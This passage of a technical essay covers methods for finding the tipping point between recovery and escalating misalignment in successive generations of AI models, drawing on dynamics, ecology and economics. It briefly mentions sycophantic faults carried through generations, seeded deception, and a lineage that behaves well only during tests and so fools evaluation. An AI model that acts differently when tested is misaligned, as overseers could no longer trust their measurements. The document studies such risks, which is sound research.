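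The errors don't cancel if they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of correct labels at random, which left the expected direction of training unchanged within the measurement error. They then flipped the same share by a rule based on the length of the answer. The cosine between the resulting direction and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical, and it was negative when the rule flipped 31%. Many alignment faults probably follow a pattern too. A sycophantic parent makes the same sort of mistake in every answer, so a bigger batch would not average it out.

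Even the benign cases have limits. Training on correct labels still did better in Wilson et al.'s experiment, with the majority answer correct on 84.5% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 77.2%. He et al. found that runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, whereas runs on 512 or more improved and then collapsed. In their most stable setup, the collapse came only after about 1,000 steps. Anyone looking for an edge therefore has to decide beforehand which score to use and how long to follow a chain before concluding that it has returned or escaped.

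### Bisection

If there is no noise, the fastest simple search is *bisection*. Researchers find one starting error from which the chain returns to the good fixed point and another from which it escapes, then start a chain halfway between them. Either outcome rules out half of the range. For the cubic map used earlier, whose edge is at 1, a search between 0.4 and 1.4 goes as follows.

| Test | Starting error | Outcome | Remaining range |
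|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | returns | 0.900 to 1.400 |
| 2 | 1.150 | escapes | 0.900 to 1.150 |
| 3 | 1.025 | escapes | 0.900 to 1.025 |
| 4 | 0.963 | returns | 0.963 to 1.025 |
| 5 | 0.994 | returns | 0.994 to 1.025 |

Five tests narrow a range from a width of 1 to about 0.03, which is below 0.05. Spacing the starting points 0.05 apart would take 19 chains, although researchers could run them all at once.

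The later tests take longer because chains that start close to the edge move away from it slowly. If the map's slope at the edge is μ, each generation multiplies a small distance from the edge by about μ, so a chain that starts at distance d needs roughly ln(D/d)/ln μ generations to reach distance D. The cubic map has μ = 1.8, so a chain that starts 0.1 from its edge gets 0.5 away in about three generations, and one that starts 0.006 away needs seven or eight. With a slope of 1.1, the same two chains would need about 17 and 46 generations. For much of that time, the chain looks as if it has settled down. For example, starting from 1.01, the cubic map gives 1.02, 1.03, 1.06, 1.11 and 1.22.

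### When chance decides the outcome

With generation noise, two chains from the same parent can end in different basins. Each starting error therefore has its own probability of escape, and the edge is no longer a sharp line. We can calculate this probability near the edge, where the map is almost linear.

Let y be a model's distance beyond the edge, with negative values inside the good basin. The chain starts at y₀ = d, and each generation multiplies the distance by μ and adds noise with standard deviation σ:

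yₖ₊₁ = μyₖ + σεₖ,

where the ε are independent standard normal variables. Dividing yₙ by μⁿ removes the growth and leaves

yₙ/μⁿ = d + σ(ε₀/μ + ε₁/μ² + … + εₙ₋₁/μⁿ).

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of y, so the chain escapes if the right-hand side settles at a positive value. The noise in it has a mean of zero and, over a long chain, a variance of

σ²(1/μ² + 1/μ⁴ + 1/μ⁶ + …) = σ²/(μ² − 1).

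The chain escapes if this noise exceeds −d, so

probability of escape = Φ(d√(μ² − 1)/σ).

The edge is in effect blurred over a distance of σ/√(μ² − 1). For the cubic map with σ = 0.05, this distance is 0.05/√2.24, or about 0.033. A chain that starts at 0.95 is 1.5 times that distance inside the basin and still escapes about 7% of the time. At 0.98 it escapes about 27% of the time, and at 0.90 only about once in 700 runs. These figures are approximate because the real curve bends. A shallower slope at the crossing widens the blur, to about 0.11 for a slope of 1.1.

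Like Hwang and colleagues' voting law, the formula divides a starting distance by accumulated noise. They point out that physicists and mathematicians derived this form long ago for other systems that start near a tipping point. The formula also shows that chance matters most in the earliest generations. The first child contributes a share 1 − 1/μ² of the variance, which is 69% for the cubic map, and the first two generations together contribute 90%.

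If a single score captures everything that matters, training several children of the same parent is a better test than following a long chain. When the parent is 0.05 beyond the edge, a child is on average only 0.04 worse than its parent, so with noise of 0.05, a single child comes out better than its parent, and so gives the wrong direction, 21% of the time. A chain followed for about four generations gives the wrong direction 7% of the time. The average of four children of the same parent does so only about 5% of the time, and researchers can train all four at once. Chains are needed when the score may miss something that matters, because a hidden fault in the parent can make the first child look corrected and the grandchildren worse.

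Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, generalize this idea to any system with noise. They replace the basin with a function that gives each starting point's probability of reaching the good state before a bad one. They also offer a version with a time limit, which suits lineages. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, it will eventually carry any chain out of any basin, so "returns" has to mean something like "is below 0.3 within ten generations".

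### Repeats and staircases

With plain bisection, one noisy result can make the search discard the true edge. In the example above, the fourth test has about a 13% chance of an accidental escape. The search would then discard everything above 0.963, including the true edge, and no later test could recover it. Such mistakes are common only within one or two blur widths of the edge, so the final answer would not be far wrong, but it would be less precise than the 0.03 it appears to be. Narrowing the range to much less than the blur is pointless unless researchers repeat the tests.

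Running three chains from each start and taking the majority result makes errors less likely. If each chain gives a misleading result with probability e, the majority does so with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is the voting map again and reduces 13% to about 5%. Repeats help least at the edge itself, where the probability is one half and a majority vote doesn't change it.

A *staircase* copes better with accidents. Researchers start a chain at some level, and start the next one a fixed step higher if it returned or a step lower if it escaped. Psychologists use this method to find the faintest sound a person can hear. With steps of 0.05 on the cubic map, one possible run is:

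0.80 returns, 0.85 returns, 0.90 returns, 0.95 returns, 1.00 returns, 1.05 escapes, 1.00 escapes, 0.95 returns, 1.00 escapes, 0.95 returns, 1.00 returns, 1.05 escapes.

The starts climb to the edge and then hover around the level where half the chains escape. The average of the starts from the first escape onwards is 1.00. An unlucky result moves the next start one step in the wrong direction, and later results correct it. If the steps are about as large as the blur, the average of n starts has a standard error of roughly 1.4/√n times the blur, so 20 starts around the edge would locate it to within about 0.01.

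A developer may care more about a nearly safe level than about the even-odds level. To find one, the rule can be changed to move up only after several returns in a row, while still moving down after any escape. If six returns are required, the starts hover around the level where six in a row have a 50% chance, so a single chain returns about 89% of the time. On the cubic map that level is about 0.96. For very small risks, it is better to estimate the edge and the blur and calculate the level from them. The level at which 1% of chains escape is 2.33 blurs inside the edge, or about 0.92 on the cubic map. Checking this level directly would be slow, since there is about a 60% chance that 50 chains started there would all return.

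The main drawback of a staircase is that each chain has to finish before the next one starts. Running several staircases in parallel saves time. Giving each one a separately seeded parent also shows whether different kinds of seeding lead to the same edge.

Seeding is also inexact, which blurs the edge further. If the parents' true errors vary around the intended level with a standard deviation of 0.05, the two sources of variation combine to a standard deviation of √(0.033² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.06. The even-odds level stays the same, but the safe level moves further inside the basin. Hwang and colleagues ran into this effect with a simpler version of their law, which ignored the shared parameters and so left out a shift in the edge that varied from question to question. That version fitted the outcomes only after they increased its step size 12 to 40 times, because unexplained variation in the edge's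 position looks like extra noise.

### The share of starts that return

*Basin stability*, which *Ambient Forcing* (2022) credits to Menck and colleagues, doesn't require the single scale that bisection and staircases need. Researchers choose a range of plausible disturbances, draw starting points from it at random, and report the share that return to the original stable state. Engineers use it to assess whether a power grid will recover from a large shock. For a lineage, the starting points would be models with random mixtures of faults.

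If 45 of 50 chains return, the estimated basin stability is b = 0.90, with a standard error of

√(b(1 − b)/50) = 0.042.

When all 50 return, the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses a standard correction, roughly equivalent to adding two returns and two escapes before calculating. Fifty returns out of 50 then give an estimated return rate of 0.96, with an error of about 0.03. The accuracy depends only on the number of chains, so 50 chains are as informative about eight kinds of misbehaviour as about one.

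Basin stability depends on how the researchers choose the starts. The cubic map's edge is at 1, but its basin stability is 0.8 if they draw errors evenly between 0 and 1.25, and 0.5 if they draw them evenly between 0 and 2. A developer could make a fragile procedure look robust by drawing mostly mild faults, so a reported figure means little without the range of errors used.

A single share also doesn't show which faults are dangerous. One remedy, which *Ambient Forcing* describes for power grids, is to disturb one part at a time and leave the rest at its normal setting. For a lineage, this would mean calculating separate shares for parents with only sycophancy, only deception and so on. This could still miss harmful combinations of faults.

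### When the edge is a surface

If alignment error is one number, the edge is a point. If it is two numbers, the edge is a curve, and if it is eight, the edge is a seven-dimensional surface. The second half of Yang and colleagues' analysis provides a two-number case with an exact answer. In their method, two models answer the same questions, and each learns from the other's majority answer instead of its own. If their accuracies on a question are p_A and p_B, both models end up right when

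p_A + p_B > 1,

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other 20%. Trained on its own votes, the weaker model would settle on the wrong answer. Trained on each other's, both should settle on the right one, because the accuracies add up to 1.1. In one of the experiments, the cross-trained models ended about 22 percentage points ahead of models trained on their own votes.

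This case also shows why researchers should test faults in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose both models start at 0.9. If only one gets worse, it can fall to 0.1 before the pair crosses the edge, a drop of 0.8. If both get worse together, they cross at 0.5, after a drop of only 0.4 each. Researchers who had tested each model separately would overestimate the safety margin by a factor of two.

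Bisection still works along any straight line from a returning start to an escaping one, but it finds only one point of the surface. If both models were trained from the same original, researchers can move along the line by blending their weights, as in seeding. They should first try a few widely spaced blends, since the line can cross the surface more than once and the midpoint is often a poor guess. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (Börner, Mehling and colleagues, 2025) tried nine evenly spaced blends of the two stable states of a climate model with about 100,000 variables. One state has a strong Atlantic current system and the other has a weak one. Only the blend closest to the strong state kept its strong current, and the other eight ended in the weak state.

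### Following the edge

A single crossing point depends on which line the researchers happened to choose. *Edge tracking* looks for the part of the surface that matters most. It works in two repeated steps:

- Bisect between a state that returns and one that escapes until the two are very close together.
- Run both forward until they have moved apart by a set amount, then bisect again between the states they have reached.

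The repeated bisection cancels the instability that would push either run away from the edge, so the pair travels along the surface. It usually converges on an *edge state*, which attracts every path that stays on the surface but is unstable to any push off it. An edge state is like a mountain pass between two valleys. Walking along the ridge leads down to the pass, but a step to either side leads into a valley. In the two-model example, the surface is the line p_A + p_B = 1, and every pair that starts exactly on it moves to the edge state at (0.5, 0.5). Many real transitions pass close to an edge state and slow down there, so it gives an idea of what a system looks like when it is close to switching basins.

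Börner and colleagues needed 39 rounds, covering about 1,400 simulated years, to follow the edge in the climate model. The current on the edge never became steady, but swung between 3 and 10 million cubic metres per second roughly every 118 years. Measurements of salt at different depths and latitudes showed that the climate was in a third state, distinct from its strong and weak states. An observer who saw only the current's strength might have thought that the climate was switching between those two.

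A second study, *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2026), used a finer, ocean-only model and made its midpoints by averaging two saved model states. It found an edge state with a flow of about 3 million cubic metres per second, compared with 21 million in the strong state and none in the collapsed one. Although the edge state's flow was intermediate, its North Atlantic held less heat than in either stable state. The path along the edge also moved well away from the straight line between the stable states. If lineages behave similarly, an equal blend of a good model and a bad one may not resemble the models from which a lineage could go either way.

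The later study also found a measurable indicator of whether the ocean current would collapse or recover. Near the edge state, the effects of heat and fresh water on surface density almost cancel. The current collapses if the net effect makes the surface water lighter and recovers if it makes it heavier. An equivalent for AI lineages might be the number of faults a parent finds in its successor minus the number it introduces. Even if the sign of this difference predicts the outcome near the good fixed point, it may not do so near the edge, so researchers would have to test it there.

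Nobody appears to have tried edge tracking on chains of models. In a continued chain, researchers could blend the weights of a returning model and an escaping one, train both lineages forward for a few generations, and blend again. In a restarted chain, which passes on only data, they could mix the two parents' training data instead. Either version would require training many models, because noise means each midpoint needs several chains to classify it. Suppose each round tests two midpoints, with five chains of five generations for each, and the pair drifts from 0.05 to 0.2 apart before the next round. With a slope of 1.8, that drift takes a little over two generations, so following the edge for ten generations would take around 200 models.

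The method also needs a reliable way to tell which side of the edge a run is on. *The edge as a Lagrangian Coherent Structure in a high-dimensional state space* (2020) warns that bisection can fail when no overall measurement can distinguish the two sides. Bisection would face this problem with a lineage that has learned to behave well only during tests, because an escaping chain could score the same as a returning one.

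Finally, the edge may not be smooth. In some systems it is fractal, with returning and escaping starts mixed together at every scale. If the share of starts with an uncertain outcome falls as the 0.1 power of the error in placing them, placing them ten times more accurately reduces that share by only about a fifth. In a lineage, generation noise would blur the finest detail and leave a broad zone where either outcome is possible. A staircase would still give an average level inside that zone, but the escape rate might rise and fall across it instead of climbing steadily. Researchers can check for this by running repeated chains from several levels on both sides of the estimated edge.

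## Hidden thresholds found by displacement in ecology and economics

Ecologists and economists also look for basin edges, such as the density below which a population dies out or the wealth below which a family falls back into poverty. Populations and families seldom stay near these thresholds for long, so ordinary records contain little information about them. To get around this, some researchers have deliberately moved populations or families close to a threshold.

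### Yeast that need neighbours

The cleanest case is a baker's yeast experiment in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew the yeast in sucrose, a sugar that the cells break down outside themselves, so each cell also feeds on what its neighbours have broken down. Yeast in a sparse culture therefore feeds badly. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and it slowed in very dense cultures as the cells competed for food.

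Each day the team moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh sucrose solution. At a *dilution factor* of 750, they kept one part in 750, so a culture had to multiply 750-fold by the next day to return to its previous density. They started cultures at a wide range of densities and followed them for about six days.

They could find the critical density from which cultures survived. Cultures that started below it died out, while those that started above it converged on a common density. Near it, replicate cultures split between the two outcomes, as chains do near any noisy edge. They could also find it from pairs of consecutive days. If n is a culture's density, the ratio

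(density tomorrow)/(density today) = nₜ₊₁/nₜ

is below 1 in sparse cultures, above 1 in moderately dense ones and below 1 again in very dense ones. The density at which the ratio first rises through 1 is the unstable fixed point, and the one at which it falls back through 1 is the stable one. Every culture contributes several points to this plot, whether it is dying or recovering.

Some arithmetic shows why the critical density depends on the dilution. At a factor of 250 every culture survived, but at 500 the sparsest died out, so sparse yeast must have multiplied somewhere between 250-fold and 500-fold in a day. Suppose the figure was 350, and that growth became 40% faster as soon as a culture reached some level of crowding. If r is the slow growth rate, T the length of the day and t the time a culture spends growing slowly, it breaks even at a factor of 750 when

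rt + 1.4r(T − t) = ln 750.

With rT = ln 350, the culture can multiply about 52-fold before it has to become crowded. At a factor of 1,400 it can multiply only 11-fold, so it has to start the day nearly five times denser.

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment at eight dilution factors and found that the critical density, which is the unstable one, rose with dilution while the stable density fell, until the two met and vanished. Beyond that tipping point every culture died. They found that both survival and extinction were possible at factors from 500 to 1,600. A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found survival at 1,400 and extinction at 1,600, and used a fitted growth model to estimate the tipping point at about 1,505. The exact figure is hard to measure because cultures near the tipping point are noisy and take a long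 time to show whether they will survive.

Dai and colleagues also watched undisturbed cultures at their stable density. As the tipping point approached, random fluctuations grew more than fourfold relative to the average density, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. This seems to contradict the earlier argument that an undisturbed lineage reveals almost nothing about its basin edge. The explanation lies in how the edge disappears. Near a collision between a stable and an unstable fixed point, most smooth maps look like

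f(x) = x + a − bx²,

which has fixed points at √(a/b) and −√(a/b). If D is the gap between them, the slope at the stable one is 1 − bD. As the gap closes, the slope approaches 1 and small disturbances take longer to die away. In the cubic family used earlier, by contrast, the edge moved inwards while the slope stayed at 0.6. Even for yeast, the slope gives the size of the gap only if b is known, and b describes the bend that small fluctuations barely reveal.

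The warning can also come too late to protect against a large shock. The team added 30 grams of salt per litre to cultures for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but the shock pushed those at higher factors, up to 825, below the critical density, and they died. Fluctuations in undisturbed cultures did not begin to grow substantially until a factor of about 1,000, so they would have given an observer little warning of the danger at 825.

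Salt is only one way of displacing a culture, and other kinds of shock might have had different boundaries. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* tested eight disturbances, including heat, glucose, and weak and strong doses of ethanol and salt, on cells with an artificial genetic switch that settle into one of two states. At a given setting of the switch, one boundary accounted well for the share of cells that changed state under each of the eight. That is good evidence that a single boundary can describe different kinds of displacement, but the switch was built to have two states, and most natural systems are less tidy. Kardar (2013), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, a commentary on the yeast study with the same title, made a similar point about laboratory microbes. They reproduce fast and researchers can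 run many populations at once, but they are not exposed to the changing surroundings and many other species that complicate real ecosystems.

### A cow for the poorest households

Economists have long suspected that poverty has an unstable threshold. A family below it may be unable to afford the equipment that would make its work profitable, and so lose what it has, while a slightly richer family in the same village buys the equipment and prospers. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh. In the villages studied, the distribution of productive assets (land, livestock, tools and vehicles) had one peak at about 280 taka and another at about 650,000, with hardly anyone in between.

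A programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, moved people into the gap. It gave very poor women training and a choice of asset bundles worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 after adjusting for local prices, and 91% chose a cow. The survey covered 23,000 households, more than 6,000 of them extremely poor, in 1,309 villages. Researchers randomly chose 20 of 40 areas to receive the programme in 2007, and the rest had to wait. Over the same period, only 5.9% of the poor households in the waiting areas had a gain as large as the value of the bundle.

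Balboni and colleagues plotted the assets of 3,292 recipient households four years after the transfer against their assets just after it. The curve was S-shaped and crossed the diagonal from below at 9,309 taka, slightly more than the price of a typical cow. Over those four years, the households that the transfer left below this level, about a third, lost 14% of their assets on average, while those above it gained 16%. The gap between the two groups widened over eleven years as households above the threshold acquired land and moved to better work.

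The median transfer fell only about 300 taka short of the threshold, roughly the cost of a cart or a livestock shed. Balboni and colleagues think the need for such assets is the most likely explanation for the threshold. A cow earns more for a family that can take milk to a distant market or shelter the animal, and a family without a cart can't rent one for a day or borrow to buy one. They add that the threshold applies to people who have had the training, because the programme changed recipients' knowledge as well as their assets. The equivalent for an AI lineage would be displacing the parent and changing the succession procedure at the same time.

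The programme assigned transfers at random, but families' existing assets were not random, so households above the threshold might have done better anyway. To check, Balboni and colleagues looked at untreated households that a transfer would have lifted above 9,309 taka. Their assets grew no faster than those of other untreated households. The S-shape also remained when the researchers allowed for differences in education and health.

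### Objections to the poverty trap

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, reanalysed the same households and concluded that the data do not establish a trap. They confirm that the programme made people substantially richer on average, but dispute the claimed threshold.

Part of it concerns the scale used to measure wealth. Balboni and colleagues used log(x/1,000 + 1), where x is a household's assets in taka. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so adding 1 keeps households with no assets in the analysis. After four years, 8.4% of households reported owning nothing. An invented group of ten households shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Each starts with 10,000 taka. Four years later, nine of them have 13,000 and one has nothing. The last column gives what Karlan and colleagues found in the real data.

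| Scale | Average change, invented group | Curve in the Bangladesh data |
|---|---|---|
| Taka | +1,700 | above the diagonal throughout |
| log(x/10,000 + 1) | +0.06 | above the diagonal throughout |
| log(x/1,000 + 1) | −0.02 | crosses at 9,309 taka |
| log(x/100 + 1) | −0.23 | does not cross |
| log(x + 1) | −0.68 | below the diagonal throughout |

The choice of scale doesn't change which households gained and which lost, but it does change the curve, which averages over them. The smaller the divisor, the more one ruined household counts against nine that did well. Balboni and colleagues give their threshold a standard error of about 140 taka, which covers sampling error on one scale but does not cover uncertainty about which scale to use. They did check that their main results held under another common transformation that allows zeros.

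One test avoids the problem by measuring only whether each household gained or lost. About 55% of those just below 9,309 taka gained, compared with about 75% of those just above. Something does seem to change near that level, even though most households just below it still gained.

Karlan and colleagues attribute the change to geography. The original study valued each transfer at the local median price of a cow, which varied widely. Nearly half the households lived where a cow alone was worth more than the threshold, so they counted as above it whatever they owned. Of the 1,549 households that had reported no assets, 769 counted as above the threshold and 780 as below, solely because of where they lived. Differences in prior assets, such as carts and sheds, can't explain why these households diverged over the long run much as the full sample did.

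Places with expensive cows tended to be richer and better educated, and fewer of them had river erosion. Six of the eight areas with cheap cows were close together in the north. When Karlan and colleagues plotted cheap-cow and expensive-cow villages separately, the steep part of the curve disappeared from both. Results from the test that counts gains and losses were less clear, since some sign of a jump remained when they grouped households into tenths by wealth but not when they used equal intervals of wealth. They also found that poor households that received no transfer grew richer faster where cows were expensive, which fits poorly with the original check on untreated households.

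The two accounts overlap. Balboni and colleagues found lower thresholds in villages where cattle earned more, so a good location could help by lowering the threshold. If location helped only in this way, each group of villages should still have its own S-shaped curve, but Karlan and colleagues found none. The most natural way to settle the question would be to give households in the same village transfers of randomly varied size, whereas BRAC gave everyone about the same amount.

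Karlan and colleagues also looked at seven similar programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh, and found no upward crossing in any of them. This is only moderate evidence against a common threshold, because the data may have been too noisy or the transfers may have left people far from the threshold. If thresholds differ between families, averaging could also produce a curve that never crosses the diagonal, and Karlan and colleagues do not doubt that some households face a threshold.

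### Crowded and thinned populations

For much of the twentieth century, ecologists argued about whether animal populations are regulated by a restoring force called *density dependence*, meaning that each animal's prospects of surviving and breeding depend on how crowded the population is or has been. Confused terminology helped prolong the debate, which Herrando-Pérez (2012) traces from exchanges in the 1950s to the 1990s and beyond. By 1995 the ecologist Charles Krebs was calling the search for density dependence a "holy grail". In *Two paradigms of population regulation*, Krebs (1995) argued that birth and death rates often show no relation to density, and that ecologists would learn more by studying disease, predation, food shortage and territory directly.

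Most of the evidence consisted of yearly counts of undisturbed populations. A population that stays near its usual size gives little information about what would happen at other sizes, just as a steady lineage gives little information about what would happen at other levels of alignment. Brook and Bradshaw (2006) add that many series cover only a few of the animal's generations, which makes real regulation easy to miss. They also note that counting errors can hide regulation or create a false appearance of it, just as test errors can make a copied fault look corrected. Statisticians devised many tests, but none proved clearly the best.

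An experimenter can change a population's density instead of waiting for it to change. A well-studied case is the California red scale, an insect pest of citrus trees that a tiny parasitic wasp called *Aphytis* keeps scarce. One theory was that the pest's numbers stayed steady because a refuge population within each tree kept resupplying the exposed parts. Murdoch, Swarbrick and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Refuge dynamics and metapopulation dynamics*, using trees without a refuge population. Fewer young insects settled on the outside of these trees and density there fell, but the remaining insects survived better. The rate of parasitism had not changed, so the wasps did not account for the better survival. The population was therefore responding to its own density, and its stability did not depend on the refuge.

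Murdoch, Briggs and Swarbrick (2005), in *Host Suppression and Stability in a Parasitoid-Host System*, pushed the pest population in the other direction by creating an outbreak. The wasps quickly brought it under control, and the pest returned to a low, stable level. After twenty years of work on the system, Murdoch and Le Goff (2006), in *Biological control*, attributed the stability mainly to two features: the wasp develops quickly compared with the pest, and the pest has a stage that the wasp can't attack. This partly meets Krebs's demand for mechanisms. However, the experiment doesn't establish how large an outbreak the wasps could control. It shows only that the threshold, if there is one, lies above the outbreak size tested.

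Displacement can also reveal regulation that looks like another process. Colorado State University's 2017 lecture notes, *Evidence of density dependence*, describe Holbrook and Schmitt's 2002 work on damselfish, which hide from predators in branching corals and anemones. When other damselfish filled the hiding places, predators killed more of the fish. Someone recording causes of death would have attributed these losses to predation and might never have connected them with crowding.

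Chains of AI models often lack the conditions that made the yeast experiment work. Density is easy to measure and largely determined how a culture would grow the next day, whereas two models with the same alignment error can have quite different successors. Dai and colleagues tracked at least 46 replicate cultures at each setting when they measured fluctuations, and they diluted them the same way every day. AI developers can afford few copies of a large model and usually change the training procedure between generations. The Bangladesh study suggests that a large sample alone would not be enough, since data on more than 3,000 households still left room for dispute about the scale and local conditions. Researchers who seeded mild faults in one base model and severe faults in another would also have the cow-price problem, with far fewer cases to help them resolve it.

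## What the design costs and how to spend a budget

A developer with a budget for only a few dozen models has to divide them among more starting points, more children per parent and longer chains. The cubic map from earlier, 0.6x + 0.4x³ with generation noise of 0.05, shows how much the division matters. Suppose researchers have a budget of 60 generations, know each parent's error exactly, and fit x′ = ax + cx³ by least squares to estimate a and c. The true value of c, which measures the bend, is 0.4.

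| Use of the 60 generations | Standard error of c |
|---|---|
| One undisturbed lineage | 10.8 |
| Ten chains of six generations, all starting at 0.8 | 0.065 |
| One child from each of 60 parents, at 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.2 | 0.024 |
| Ten children at each of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.019 |
| 40 children at 0.6 and 20 at 1.2 | 0.015 |

For the undisturbed lineage, the earlier formula gives 83.6/√60, which is 27 times the size of c. For the six-level design, the sums of x², x⁴ and x⁶ over the 60 parents are 36.4, 36.4 and 43.0. A multiple of x can account for 36.4²/36.4 = 36.4 of the x⁶ sum, which leaves 6.6. The standard error is therefore 0.05/√6.6 ≈ 0.019.

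The range of starts matters more than anything else. If X is the largest starting error, n the number of generations and σ the noise, the best possible design for measuring c has a standard error of

4σ/(X³√n).

Halving X makes this eight times as large, and it would take 64 times as many generations to make up the loss.

### Single generations and long chains

In a chain that starts with an error of 0.8, the error falls to 0.685, 0.539, 0.386, 0.255 and 0.160 in successive generations. The cubic term adds 0.205 to the first child's error, 0.128 to the second's, 0.063 to the third's and only 0.023 to the fourth's, which is less than half the noise. If the researchers already know the slope, the first generation provides two-thirds of the chain's information about c, and the first three provide 99%. In that case, a chain of six gives about as much information about c as one and a half single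 generations started from 0.8.

When the slope is unknown, the later generations help measure it. Ten chains that start at 0.8 then do nearly as well as 60 single generations spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, which give a standard error of 0.060. The chains do worse than the six-level design in the table mainly because they never go above 0.8. They also take six rounds of training instead of one.

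In return, the chains need only ten seeded parents. The best number of children per parent depends on what a parent costs. Suppose parents with the same score pass on slightly different amounts of error, and that this variation has a standard deviation τ. The best number of children for each is

m = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a parent / cost of a child).

If τ is 0.025 and a parent costs a quarter as much as a child, m is 1, so every child should have its own parent. If a parent instead needs a long reinforcement-learning run that costs sixteen times as much as a child, m is 8.

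Long chains are still necessary when the change in one generation poorly predicts the change in the next, as with the preference for owls, which faded much faster in the first step than in later ones. Hidden faults and slopes very close to 1 also take several generations to detect. If the researchers check for such problems by using 48 generations on the six levels and 12 on two chains of six from 0.8, the standard error of c rises only from 0.019 to 0.022. The map predicts that the chains will end near 0.10. If a hidden fault held them at 0.3, their average would be about four standard errors above that prediction.

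### Choosing the starts

The last design in the table measures c as precisely as any 60 starts can, provided the map is a linear term plus a cubic term and no start may exceed 1.2. But two starting levels cannot test whether the map has that shape. Suppose the true map is instead the one that follows 0.6x up to 0.5 and then climbs with a slope of 1.4. Its edge is also at 1. The children's averages would be about 0.44 and 1.28, and the curve 0.622x + 0.309x³ would fit both exactly. That curve puts the edge at 1.11, with an apparent uncertainty of about 0.01. A developer who trusted it would consider a parent at 1.05 safe, although its descendants would get steadily worse.

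With six levels, the best cubic curve misses one of the averages by 0.044, nearly three times that average's standard error, so the researchers would have good reason to reject the cubic. Schoukens and Ljung warn that errors in the assumed form of a nonlinear model often outweigh the noise, and that some classical results about identifying systems no longer hold in that case.

*Space-filling* designs spread the starts as evenly as possible over the region of interest, without assuming a curve. On a single scale, this loses little precision. Placing 60 parents at 60 levels gives a standard error of 0.024 and leaves no gap wider than 0.02 in which a jump could go unnoticed. With eight kinds of misbehaviour, testing every combination of six levels would take 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, parents. The *Latin hypercube* is a common compromise that gives each of the 60 parents a different level of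 each kind of misbehaviour. It covers each range evenly but leaves most combinations untested.

Engineers often can't place a system in a chosen state and have to drive it there. Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, trained an agent to do this on two simulated oscillators. They divided the region of interest into a 30-by-30 grid and gave the agent a point for entering a new square, plus a bonus that shrank with each visit to the same square. On a mass with a nonlinear spring, the agent's path spanned 72% of the region, compared with 47% for the best of three conventional inputs. On the other system, it spanned less of the region than two of the conventional inputs but covered its area more evenly.

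Researchers who can seed a parent at any level don't need such an agent. It would be more useful if they could only change a lineage's error slightly in each generation. But the agent has to train on a model of the system that the experiment is meant to identify. Witmeur and colleagues used the exact equations, which nobody has for a succession procedure. They also haven't yet fitted models to the data their inputs produce, so they haven't yet shown that better coverage improves predictions.

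When they ran an existing space-filling method without a limit on input size, its inputs peaked at 1,533 and 855, far above the limit of 400 set for the comparison. A search for coverage alone will go to extremes, so researchers working with lineages have to build in the safety limit from the start. On the spring system, the agent left the centre at once and never returned, which gave it the largest single gap of the four inputs. In a lineage, the centre corresponds to ordinary models, which the developer's existing records already cover.

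A *sequential* design uses early results to place later starts. The most useful starts for locating the edge are close to it, but nobody knows beforehand where it is. Researchers could train four children at each of the six levels, estimate the edge to within about 0.016, and then run the remaining 36 generations at the estimated edge. If the cubic form is right, the final uncertainty would be about 0.009, compared with 0.010 for spreading all 60 generations evenly across the levels. The gain is small because the first guess at the range was good. If the edge were at 3, all six levels would lie deep inside the basin, and only a later round could reach it.

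A staircase is slow because each start depends on the result of the last one. If a generation takes a day, running 60 generations consecutively takes two months, while running them in two batches takes two days. Researchers should also keep a few starts well away from the apparent edge, because the map may cross the diagonal again further out. They should fix the rules for choosing starts and for stopping before they see any results. Otherwise they may stop as soon as the answer looks good.

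### The price of a generation

One generation takes little compute for small models. Each method that Chen and colleagues tested had about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre GPU. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used two H200s for each run with an 8-billion-parameter model. Writing the training answers took 30 to 90 minutes, and training on them took another 20. The 70-billion-parameter models needed four H200s for about three times as long.

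More demanding kinds of training cost much more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to bargain. One run took up to 192 GPU-hours, and the whole project needed about 3,000, including comparison runs and discarded debugging runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports 1,152 GPU-hours to train a 35-billion-parameter model to operate a computer. The table converts these figures to dollars at $6.88 an hour, which *AIProver* (2026) gives as Amazon's list price on 24 September 2026 for an H100, a slightly older GPU than the H200. The dollar amounts are rough because the studies used different GPUs.

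| One generation | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute training run, small model | 0.5 | $3 | $200 |
| Consistency training, 8 billion parameters | 1.7–3.7 | $11–25 | $700–1,500 |
| Consistency training, 70 billion parameters | 10–22 | $69–151 | $4,100–9,100 |
| Reinforcement learning, bargaining | up to 192 | up to $1,300 | up to $79,000 |
| Computer-use training, 35 billion parameters | 1,152 | $7,900 | $476,000 |

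Even the modest rise from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the number of random seeds per experiment. Africa and Mani used five on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but had the budget for only one at 70 billion.

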